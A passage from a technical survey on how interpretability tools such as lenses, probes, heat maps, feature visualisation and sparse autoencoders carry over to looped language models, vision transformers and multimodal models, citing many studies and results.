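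Steering what a model is already saying is evidently easier than getting it to report something new. Wang and Reid suggest that reporting something new depends on deep supervision, because only Ouro had both. But Ouro and Huginn also differ in size, layout and training data. Deep supervision may help, but it can't be the only route, because Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the lens, had found that a model without loops could report injected concepts.

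### Where the loops settle

A tool fitted on one pass is more likely to work on later ones if the passes settle into a pattern. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for up to 128 passes, mostly on 256 GSM8K problems. In Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loops, each layer soon reached a fixed point, where its output stopped changing from one pass to the next. Different layers had different fixed points, so the state repeated the same cycle on every pass. In the fourth model, Ouro, the state kept drifting.

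A one-number version of the update shows why feeding the input back in can help:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\, s_t + e.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$ and $e = 3$, a state that starts at zero goes to 3, 3.75, 3.94 and 3.98, approaching 4. With $\rho = 1$, it goes to 3, 6, 9 and 12 and keeps growing. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with these two values of $\rho$ and ran them for more than the 16 passes used in training. The model with $\rho = 0.25$ kept working as before, while the one with $\rho = 1$ got worse at predicting text and its attention patterns drifted.

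They also found that a loop often resembles a complete ordinary transformer. In Ouro, each loop first mixes information across tokens, much as Llama models do. Probes for the answer to a multiple-choice question work best around the middle of the loop, and the logit lens works best at the end. Early layers of the later loops then move the state out of the output format again, which fits the conversion that Wang and Reid inferred. Huginn's attention did not match that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues examined. Existing knowledge about which depth to probe in a dense transformer may therefore apply to each loop of Ouro, but not to Huginn.

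Ouro's drift matters less within its normal four loops than beyond them. By the end of loop 3, the model's top prediction matches its final one for 92% of tokens. But tools will probably need refitting if Ouro runs for more loops than it was trained on.

### Hidden chains of thought

If a looped model reasons in steps, its intermediate results might appear in order across the passes. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer without writing out its working. It got only 19% right, so they analysed 67 solved problems whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They decoded the state at each pass with the logit lens or with a "coda lens", which first runs the state through Huginn's closing layers.

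If a model solves $2 \times 3 + 1$ in hidden steps, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in the token rankings before 7. Instead, both rose together in the first few passes, with 7 ranked higher. More passes also helped little on GSM8K. Accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% with written reasoning. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a readable chain of thought but did not rule one out.

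The two lenses disagreed sharply about the same activations. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words like "friendships" and "impulse" where the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the coda lens failed instead. The later lens work partly explains the disagreement. Huginn's state changes format within each pass, and a readout works only where it fits that format. The later work also shows that concepts that Huginn doesn't output can be read from its activations, which the 2025 result might have led people to doubt.

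But it does not show a chain of steps. "Tokyo" is the final answer to its question rather than an intermediate step, and on a version of the boot riddle that Huginn got wrong, Italy hardly appeared at any depth. When Wang and Reid swapped the intermediate concept in two-step questions, the answer changed in only 5 of 90 trials. The arithmetic problems may also be too short for this test. Each pass has four layers, so Huginn could complete both steps within one or two passes, and comparing passes would not separate them.

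Small models trained on longer chains do show ordered steps when researchers use trained linear probes instead of the model's own unembedding. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter looped model on 2,000 invented facts and asked questions that required up to ten of them in a row. Decoding with the model's own unembedding did not reveal the intermediate results at any pass. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, used trained linear probes on models that seem to follow the same recipe, and found the intermediate results appearing one after another in the right order.

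Massoli and colleagues also showed that the model uses them by replacing the part of the state that encoded the current entity with the corresponding part from another question. The later entities and the final answer changed to match the replacement. When the replacement encoded the same entity but came from a different route, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. So failing to find reasoning steps with a vocabulary lens is weak evidence that there are none. Lu and colleagues used only vocabulary lenses, and nobody seems to have repeated their arithmetic test with trained probes.

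### Models that pass thoughts between tokens

Coconut and CODI are methods for training a model to reason silently. The model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a word. These inputs, called latent tokens, lengthen the sequence rather than adding depth as a loop does. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama with each method, using six latent tokens.

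On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without latent tokens, so there was nothing in the tokens to interpret. The tokens did matter on school maths problems. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The unembedding turns the model's hidden states into 30, then 40, then 70, which are the steps a person would write.

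Across the four models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems and 24–36% of the others. They found solutions taken from unrelated problems in at most 8%. The 65–93% range treats numbers in the question as already available to the model. Without that assumption, the rate falls to 8–17% for three of the four models, because they encode results but seldom the numbers used to compute them.

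Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested traces without knowing the correct solution, by changing a number in the question and checking whether the decoded step changed to match. For GPT-2 with Coconut, 67% of correct answers had a trace in which every step passed all three such checks. This is encouraging, but both training methods use written solutions, which may be why the hidden steps look like written ones. They also do not claim that the traces they decoded caused the answers.

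### Models that decide when to stop

A looped model can save computation by using fewer passes on easy tokens. In the usual design a small gate reads the state after each pass and gives a probability $e_t$ of stopping there. The chance of stopping at pass $t$ is then

$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - e_j),$$

with any remaining probability assigned to the last pass, and the model stops once the running total reaches a threshold. Ouro's gate gives its four loops average probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. For a token with exactly these values and a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after loop 3, where the total is 0.51.

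The gate chooses when to stop, and during training it also determines how much each pass counts towards the loss. The loss is roughly $\sum_t q_t \ell_t$, where $\ell_t$ is the prediction error after pass $t$, so passes to which the gate assigns a low $q_t$ receive little training. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated the two roles on arithmetic problems with up to six passes. They trained some models with fixed weights in place of $q_t$ and stopped them once the top answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up. With weights that favoured early passes, these models reached 99% accuracy after an average of 1.55 passes. Models trained with a simple learned gate and the same preference for early passes needed an average of 2.80 passes to reach 95% and never reached 98%. Fitting a new gate to the frozen states of the learned-gate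 models did not help, so the states themselves were worse.

Simple stopping rules did about as well as the trained gate across two Ouro models and six benchmarks. They were more accurate in 5 of 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in 7. One can therefore partly infer a gate's decision to stop from the model's confidence.

Halting can also cause a tool to read the wrong state. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), Ouro's released code always runs all four loops, then picks for each token which loop's state to use for the prediction. If the code picks loop 2, a tool that records only the last loop stores a state that did not produce the prediction. In a model that stops early, some virtual layers would not exist for some tokens, and a patch could change how many loops the model runs. Researchers would need to repeat the test with the number of loops held fixed, as they hold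 the choice of experts fixed in a mixture-of-experts model.

### Does supervising every pass keep a model readable?

Scoring a model's prediction after every pass during training makes the predictions at those points readable. In Ouro, the logit lens gives the model's eventual output word at 64–71% of positions when applied at the end of a loop, but at only 1–7% when applied mid-loop. Massoli and colleagues tested supervision more directly by training small looped models on invented biographies. When they scored only the last of eight loops, the facts became nearly fully readable 48% of the way through the loops for 20,000 people and 84% of the way for 100,000. When they scored every loop and gave each its own readout, almost everything was readable after the first loop in all eight set-ups.

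Other looped models are readable without direct supervision of their intermediate passes. Huginn's states give the right next word at 15–25% of positions at every depth of the core. Wang and Reid suggest that varying the number of passes in training acts as a hidden form of supervision, since any pass might be the last. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, always trained with the same number of passes and scored only the last, so that explanation can't account for their results. Their task was to follow arrows around a ring of 16 nodes, and a four-layer block looped eight times learned to advance through the nodes gradually. Linear probes could read each node in turn, and patching confirmed that the model relied on these representations. Its reasoning was easier to follow than that of an ordinary 32-layer transformer that solved the same task, which showed nothing past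 the starting node until layer 26, then all the remaining nodes within five layers.

Supervision also leaves some things uncontrolled. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, point out that a loss can correct only what the readout passes on to it. Most readouts rescale the state to a standard length first, so the loss $\mathcal L$ doesn't change when the state $h$ gets longer:

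$$\mathcal L(\alpha h) = \mathcal L(h) \text{ for all } \alpha > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla \mathcal L(h) \cdot h = 0.$$

In two looped models scored after each of four loops, the average length of the final state grew to 39,207 in the model with 44 million parameters and 56,051 in the one with 129 million. Removing the rescaling from the readout kept these lengths at 44 and 77, respectively, and improved both models' text prediction.

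Such growth would make a steering vector of fixed size ineffective, because the readout responds only to the state's direction. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 40 turns the state by 14 degrees, but adding it to a state of length 39,207 turns it by about 0.015 degrees. Ouro and Huginn avoid this problem because they rescale the state inside the loop. Sharma and Vu demonstrate the blind spot only for length, and it remains open whether meaningful content can escape supervision in the same way.

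The evidence suggests that supervision makes a model's current best answer readable at chosen points. The evidence that it also exposes the steps leading to that answer is weaker. In Ouro, supervision may be why lenses and some edits fail to transfer from one loop to the next. A cleaner test would train two models of realistic size that differ only in supervision.

None of the looped models in these studies has more than 3.5 billion parameters, and most of the controlled experiments used models with fewer than 150 million. Negative results are especially hard to interpret in models this small. Huginn answered only 25 of the 90 two-step questions correctly before any edits, so when swapping a concept doesn't change its answer, the tool may have failed or the model may not have been taking the intermediate step at all.

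## Image classifiers: from convolutional networks to vision transformers

The designs covered so far are recent, and researchers are still adapting their tools to them. Image recognition went through an earlier change of architecture that is largely complete, so we can check what happened to the older tools. Until 2020, nearly all leading image classifiers were convolutional networks, and researchers had built many tools for looking inside them. Vision transformers then replaced convolutional networks in much of the field within a few years. Most of the tools are still used in some form, and several of those that became less popular had problems unrelated to the new architecture.

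### The convolutional toolkit

A convolutional network slides small filters, say 5 by 5 pixels, across an image and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Later layers apply filters to these maps, and pooling steps shrink them, so deep channels respond to large parts of the image. Much of the interpretability work used InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, and ResNet-50, a residual network.

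Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a channel responds to. A researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the channel's activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[\sum_p f_p(x) - \lambda R(x)\Big],$$

where $f_p(x)$ is the channel's activation at position $p$ and $R$ penalises noisy images. Network dissection instead uses real photographs in which people have outlined objects, materials and textures. It labels a channel "dog" if the places where the channel is most active overlap well with the outlined dogs.

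Chris Olah and colleagues combined such labels with the weights to trace circuits in InceptionV1. A filter's weights can be displayed as a small image, which showed them that a car detector responds to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. The best-studied units were curve detectors, each of which responds to curves of one orientation.

Grad-CAM, the most widely used form of class activation map, explains a single prediction with a heat map. For class $c$ with score $y_c$, it weights each channel $A_k$ in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient over the $N$ positions:

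$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{k,p}}, \qquad \text{map}(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,p}\Big).$$

TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether a concept affects a classifier's prediction of a class. To test whether stripes affect the prediction of "zebra", a researcher trains a linear probe to separate striped images from random ones and takes the probe's direction $v$, which points towards "striped". The TCAV score for "zebra" is the share of zebra images for which a small step along $v$ raises the classifier's zebra score.

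### What vision transformers changed

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer in October 2020. It cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses only that token. The number of tokens stays the same from the first layer to the last, whereas a convolutional network's feature maps shrink. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) explains that attention can imitate a local filter but does not have to.

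*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets, a type of convolutional network, layer by layer. Even in the lowest layers of a vision transformer, some attention heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the transformer's last third did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. Researchers who know which depth to study in a ResNet therefore need to adjust it for a vision transformer.

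The residual stream also mattered more in transformers than in convolutional networks. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the skip connection in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it. Some of the differences between the two architectures depended on training data as well as design. Large transformers did not learn to attend locally in their early layers when they were trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images instead of a collection of 300 million.

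### Probes carried over, but heat maps needed new rules

Linear probes worked on both convolutional networks and vision transformers with the same fitting procedure, but in transformers the results depended on which token was probed. Single patch tokens in the upper layers predicted the image's class poorly in a transformer trained with a class token, but well in one trained to classify from the average of all patches. Someone who probed only patch tokens could wrongly conclude that the class-token model had not recognised the object.

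TCAV needs only activations and gradients, so it should also work on vision transformers after refitting. Network dissection needs a map of where a unit is active, and a vision transformer provides one because each neuron has a value for every patch.

Heat maps needed more work to transfer to vision transformers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) tested several methods on ViT-B/16. It measured how well each map overlapped with the object in the image. It also masked pixels in order of relevance and averaged the model's accuracy over masking levels from 10% to 90% of the image. If a map is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when they are masked last.

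| Method | Overlap with object (%) | Accuracy, most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 32.9 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.8 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Attention weights, one layer | 46.4 | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 55.4 | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 62.0 | 17.0 | 54.2 |

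Grad-CAM doesn't work at the output of a vision transformer's last layer, because the classifier reads only the class token and the gradient for every patch is therefore zero. Chefer and colleagues instead applied it inside the last attention layer, where it ran but performed poorly.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the inputs of each layer, back to the pixels, keeping the total constant. The standard rule assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU but not in a vision transformer. Suppose a skip connection adds 100 and −99 to give 1, with relevance 1. Dividing that relevance in proportion to the inputs assigns them 100 and −99, which still sum to 1 but are far larger in magnitude. Attention also multiplies two computed quantities, $y = uv$. The rule gives each of them the full relevance, since $u \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial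 u} \cdot \frac{1}{y} = 1$ and likewise for $v$, so the total doubles.

Chefer and colleagues rescaled the relevance at both kinds of step to restore the total. They then combined it with the gradient of each attention pattern $A^{(b)}$:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(B)},$$

where $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance at block $b$ and the plus sign keeps only positive values. The class token's row of $C$ is the heat map. Attention rollout uses the same product with $A^{(b)}$ in place of the bracket. Because it ignores the class score, it draws the same map whichever class the researcher asks about. In a photograph of two animals, only the new method gave accurate separate maps for each. Rollout nearly matched it when the least relevant pixels went first, so its advantage there was small.

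The table doesn't show how much worse Grad-CAM performs on transformers than on convolutional networks, because Chefer and colleagues did not run it on a convolutional network. Heat maps also had a mixed record before transformers. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that many of them fail simple sanity checks, and several methods produced nearly the same map for every class on convolutional networks too.

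Users have been slow to replace the older methods. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still warns that Grad-CAM and rollout often highlight both dogs in a picture when the prediction concerns only one. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the same team extended relevance propagation to models that combine images and text.

### Feature visualisation worked in one place and was unreliable everywhere

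Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, began by applying feature visualisation to the keys, queries and values of attention heads. The results were mostly high-frequency noise that looked alike at every depth. The same procedure worked on the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. One neuron's image looked like gravel, and the neuron responded strongly to a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, but only at the patches that showed gravel. The team obtained such images from 38 models, including several variants of the basic vision transformer.

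Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to size. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 neurons per feed-forward block but only 768 numbers in the keys, queries or values, so each of those numbers has to represent more concepts. Single coordinates of a key may also be meaningless, because rotating a head's queries and keys together changes none of its attention scores. Neurons can't be rotated this way. If so, visualising well-chosen directions in the smaller spaces should work better than visualising their coordinates.

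As in convolutional networks, early layers in vision transformers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to parts and then whole objects. But with the object masked out, ViT-B/16 reached a normalised top-five accuracy of 32% from the background alone, compared with 19% for ResNet-50. The masks were rectangles, so the edges of the background give some hints about the object. The transformers also depended less on fine texture than the convolutional networks did.

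Raghu and colleagues found that patches still matched their own locations after the last layer, but Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that this layer spreads the same global information across all patches. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the class token's classifier to single patches after the last layer, it was right 76% of the time on average, compared with 84% for the class token. The two groups' models had different training data, and both findings could be right for the models studied. If so, a heat map computed at the last layer would be useful in models like Raghu's and nearly uniform in models like Ghiasi's.

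By then, however, researchers were finding problems with feature visualisation on its original architecture. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a small circuit into InceptionV1 that recognises whether an input is a real photograph or a synthetic visualisation. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualisation without changing accuracy.

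Those networks were sabotaged, but visualisations from an ordinary InceptionV1 also failed a basic check. If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those from cat photographs than activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's maximum and minimum activations, and the inputs that produce them, cannot guarantee better predictions of its response to other inputs than always guessing the midpoint. This holds for neural networks in general and even for convex functions.

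The theorem concerns guarantees, so visualisations may still be informative in typical cases. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. Ghiasi and colleagues paired each visualisation with real photographs that activate the same neuron. This helps, though others have shown how to manipulate those examples too. The tool's decline therefore provides little evidence about differences between architectures.

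### Patches that stop describing the image

Vision transformers also brought a new tool, a map of how strongly the class token attends to each patch. In DINO, a 2021 model trained without labels, these maps outlined objects so well that other researchers used them to find objects automatically. The same approach worked badly on DINO's 2023 successor, DINOv2.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced the failure to about 2% of patch tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens were in areas with little detail, such as plain backgrounds, but received much of the attention. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training was complete, and only in the larger DINOv2 models.

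These outlier tokens held less information than normal tokens about the position of their own patches. A linear probe located a normal token's patch 42% of the time, but an outlier's only 23%. Outliers were much more useful for classifying the whole image. On a test of aircraft types, a probe on one outlier token scored 79%, compared with 17% for one normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches as working memory.

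To fix this, they trained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The long vectors disappeared from the image and the maps became clean. Object discovery on one set of photographs improved from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images. It fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1, so cleaner maps did not always improve object discovery.

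The outliers can also distort other tools. If 2% of tokens have length 10 and the rest have length 1, the outliers contribute $0.02 \times 10^2 = 2$ to the average squared length and the rest contribute 0.98. An SAE trained to minimise squared error on unscaled activations would therefore get about two-thirds of its training signal from tokens that do not describe their patches. Rescaling all tokens to the same length first would avoid this.

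*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) confirmed the central results but found that several did not generalise. Small models can have outliers too. In one DINOv2 model, some patches drew excessive attention without having long vectors, so a check based on vector length would miss them. Designs that shrink the image from stage to stage, as convolutional networks do, also behaved differently. In PVT, one such design, outliers were less useful than normal tokens for classifying the image, but their position could be predicted from them 100% of the time. That score would also result if the outliers always fell in the same place.

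Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided retraining by finding the neurons responsible for the outliers. In an OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer consistently had large activations at the outliers. Copying their highest activation to another patch and setting them to zero elsewhere moved the outlier to that patch. Moving it to an added blank token cleaned the attention maps and left accuracy unchanged. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs this memory somewhere. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, use some training, but less than full retraining, to teach a copy of the model with registers from the unmodified original.

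Architecture alone doesn't explain the outliers, since DINO is also a vision transformer and has none. DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP all have them, but researchers noticed them only because object discovery failed on DINOv2.

### Tools come back from language models

While vision researchers adapted their tools, much of the circuits work moved to language models. Barez and colleagues note that large-scale studies of features and circuits in modern convolutional networks remain limited. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 were as easy to study after transformers arrived as before, but fewer people were studying them.

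After SAEs succeeded on language models, researchers returned to InceptionV1 and applied them there. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found SAE features that closely matched the known curve detectors, and others for orientations that had no neuron. The earlier catalogue was therefore accurate but incomplete, because it counted only single neurons. This is unusually good evidence for SAEs, since researchers had already used other methods to work out what some of the features should be. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied a similar method to the network's parallel branches and reported examples of features spread across layers.

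SAEs needed few changes to work on vision transformers, because these models have the same kind of residual stream as language models. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit, supports more than 75 image and video models. It keeps the naming and recording conventions of TransformerLens, a standard package for language models, so people who know one can use the other.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined features from every layer of three vision transformers. It found edges and curves in early layers, as in convolutional networks, and more abstract features later, such as one for the foreheads of various animals. These findings therefore transfer across architectures. Findings about circuits transfer less well, because a vision transformer determines which patches exchange information separately for each image, so no fixed filter shows the connections.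 How well people can interpret vision SAEs is still under study, for example in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

Lenses are more restricted because a classifier's output matrix can decode an intermediate vector only into the classes the model was trained on, often 1,000 of them. DINOv2 has no built-in vocabulary, so a researcher would have to train a readout first.

### How long adaptation took

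Publication dates give a rough measure of the delay. The table counts from October 2020, when the vision transformer appeared.

| Tool | Work on vision transformers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance heat maps | Chefer and colleagues, December 2020 | 2 months |
| Linear probes and layer comparisons | Raghu and colleagues, August 2021 | 10 months |
| Feature visualisation | Ghiasi and colleagues, December 2022 | 26 months |
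| Attention maps without artefacts | Darcet and colleagues, September 2023 | 35 months |
| Shared toolkit with SAEs | Prisma, April 2025 | 54 months |

*Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) presented another way to visualise neurons two months before Ghiasi and colleagues published theirs. The last row overstates the delay, since SAEs became popular for language models only in 2023. The delay was probably under a year for the simplest tools and two to three years for most of the toolkit. Tracing circuits by hand, as was done in InceptionV1, still has no full equivalent in vision transformers after six years.

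These delays depended as much on researchers' interest as on the difficulty of the work. Chefer and colleagues took two months, even though they had to derive new propagation rules. Feature visualisation took more than two years, even though the main fix was to look at feed-forward neurons and each image took at most 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Adaptation can go faster when more people work on a problem. For example, researchers fitted the Jacobian lens to looped models within five months of its release.

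However, language researchers already knew the transformer architecture well before this shift. Raghu and colleagues describe vision transformers as almost identical to those used for text, and attention rollout, registers and Prisma's conventions all draw on language research. An architecture that was new to everyone would lack that head start, so two to three years could be too optimistic.

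## Multimodal models

Many language models now accept images, and some accept audio or control robots. Developers usually build one by attaching an image encoder, often a vision transformer, to a language model already trained on text. Tools fitted on that model's text often partly work on images too, which is artefact transfer from one kind of input to another. Models trained on images and text together from the start keep the two kinds of token further apart, and there is less evidence that tools fitted on text work on their images.

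### Attached encoders and mixed training

In the adapter design, the encoder produces one vector per image patch, and a small network called the adapter converts each vector to the width of the language model's residual stream. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called image tokens, as if they were embedded words. LLaVA 1.5, a widely studied open model, gets 576 tokens per image from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. Some developers train only the adapter, while others also fine-tune the language model.

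Natively multimodal models, such as Chameleon and Emu3, are trained from scratch rather than built on an existing language model. They convert each image into codes from a fixed list and learn to predict codes and words in a single sequence.

Tools fitted on text are more likely to work on images in the adapter design. If the language model stays frozen, these tools remain as valid for text as before. The adapter must produce vectors that the existing layers can use, and an easy way to do that is to use the directions those layers already read. But it could also produce vectors that lead to the right answers without resembling any text. There is less reason to expect a native model to represent a red patch and the word "red" along the same direction, and such a model has no text-only predecessor whose SAEs researchers could reuse.

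### From the word "red" to an orange picture

Researchers should test whether a text direction applies to images by using it both to read a model's activations and to steer the model. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a small demonstration with colour in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used the 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2, which combines an image encoder with the language model Gemma 2 9B and was trained further on images and text. They took the text feature for "red" from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and scaled its direction $v_{\text{red}}$ to length 1.

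For a reading test, one could run the same SAE on image tokens and check whether the red feature responds more to red patches than to others. For the steering test, Gan and colleagues showed the model a plain yellow-orange image and added $\alpha\, v_{\text{red}}$ at layer 20, only to the image tokens.

Without steering, the model's most likely answer was yellow-orange. "Orange" peaked at $\alpha = 50$, and "red" became the most likely answer above 75. The intermediate rise of "orange" suggests that the model combined the added direction with the colour it already represented, because a vector that only pushed the word "red" into the answer would be expected to raise "red" directly. A random vector of the same length and a question about something other than colour would make good controls.

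Reading and steering can give different results. Suppose a text-fitted probe scores red things at 2 and others at −2, with a threshold of zero. If every image token is shifted by the same vector $m$, and $m$ lowers the probe's score by 3, red patches score −1 and other patches −5. The probe then finds no red anywhere, although it still ranks the patches perfectly. A difference of means is immune to such a shift:

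$$(\bar h_{\text{red}} + m) - (\bar h_{\text{other}} + m) = \bar h_{\text{red}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}.$$

A probe trained on text to detect red may need only a new threshold if it seems to fail on images. If the model represents red along a different direction in images, changing the threshold will not help. Steering with the direction found in text might still work, because later layers may respond to that direction at any token position.

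### Where image tokens become readable as words

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) first tested which image tokens LLaVA 1.5 relies on by replacing selected tokens with an average image token and asking the model to describe the picture. When they replaced an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in all, the model missed 72% of the objects it had previously named. Replacing 40 random tokens affected only 2%, and replacing the outlier tokens that vision transformers use as working memory affected 5%, so most of the information about an object is in the tokens at its location.

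They then applied the logit lens to the image tokens in 170 photographs. In the best layer for each photograph, the lens's top word was the object's class name for 23.7% of the tokens covering the object. That layer was on average the 26th of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was only 6.5%, and the best layer was again late in the network. Choosing the best layer for each image raises these percentages, but requiring the exact class name lowers them. On one patterned sweater, for example, the lens returned the beginning of "diamond".

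A lens's reading of an image token may depend on the question as well as the image. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the readings depend on the image alone when the image comes first and tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. In the paper's example, tokens on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. PaliGemma 2 lets image tokens attend to the question, so a reading of "red" could come from a question about whether the object is red.

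The logit lens misses much of what image tokens contain. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares image tokens with the model's activations on about 3 million image captions, instead of with its output vocabulary. It labels each image token with the words whose in-context activations, at any of eight layers, have the highest cosine similarity to it. Across 15 models and all layers, a judge model found a fitting word among the top five for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The tuned lens, which often helps on text, did no better than the logit lens.

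Krojer and colleagues also found a likely reason, which is that image tokens entering the first layer already resemble text activations from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16. They match neither the embedding nor the unembedding matrix well. The 68% may overstate how well the method works, because all its candidate words come from image captions and one loose match out of five is enough. On two larger models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, the figure was only 33–35%. The study also did not test whether the words it found affect the model's answers.

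### Text SAEs on image tokens

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing SAEs transfer to image inputs. They froze CLIP and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained only a linear adapter between them, and ran the Gemma Scope SAEs on the image tokens. In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed these tokens poorly and activated far too many features. Around layer 18 of 26, reconstruction error, sparsity and the fit between feature descriptions and image content all approached the values for text.

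This seems to contradict the finding that image tokens are readable from the first layer. Both can be true if early image tokens resemble text from the middle layers. An SAE fitted on layer-2 text would then fail on layer-2 image tokens, while one fitted on layer-12 text might work on those same tokens. This would be easy to check with existing SAEs.

Late alignment is not universal either. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reproduced it in two Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the image tokens never came to fit the text SAEs at any depth. Their remedy, VISTA, leaves the SAEs alone and changes the adapter. During training it adds a penalty for image tokens that the text SAEs cannot reconstruct:

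$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell) - e^\ell \rVert_2^2,$$

where $e^\ell$ is the activation of an image token at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is the set of layers with the penalty. With the penalty, image tokens fitted the text SAEs from the first layer, in Llama as well as Gemma. In the smaller Gemma, the strongest features matched the image's content about three times as often.

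A good match could be an artefact of training against the SAE, so Kravets and colleagues tested the match by steering. In 100 photographs, they removed an object by subtracting its text direction from the patches that showed it, or replaced it by adding another object's direction. A judge gave 2 points for a clean change, 1 if the new description also contained invented details, and 0 for failure. The table shows averages for the smaller Gemma with three image encoders. Localisation is how often the token that most strongly activates an object's feature lies on that object.

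| Encoder | Localisation | Removal, ordinary adapter | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary adapter | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93% | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

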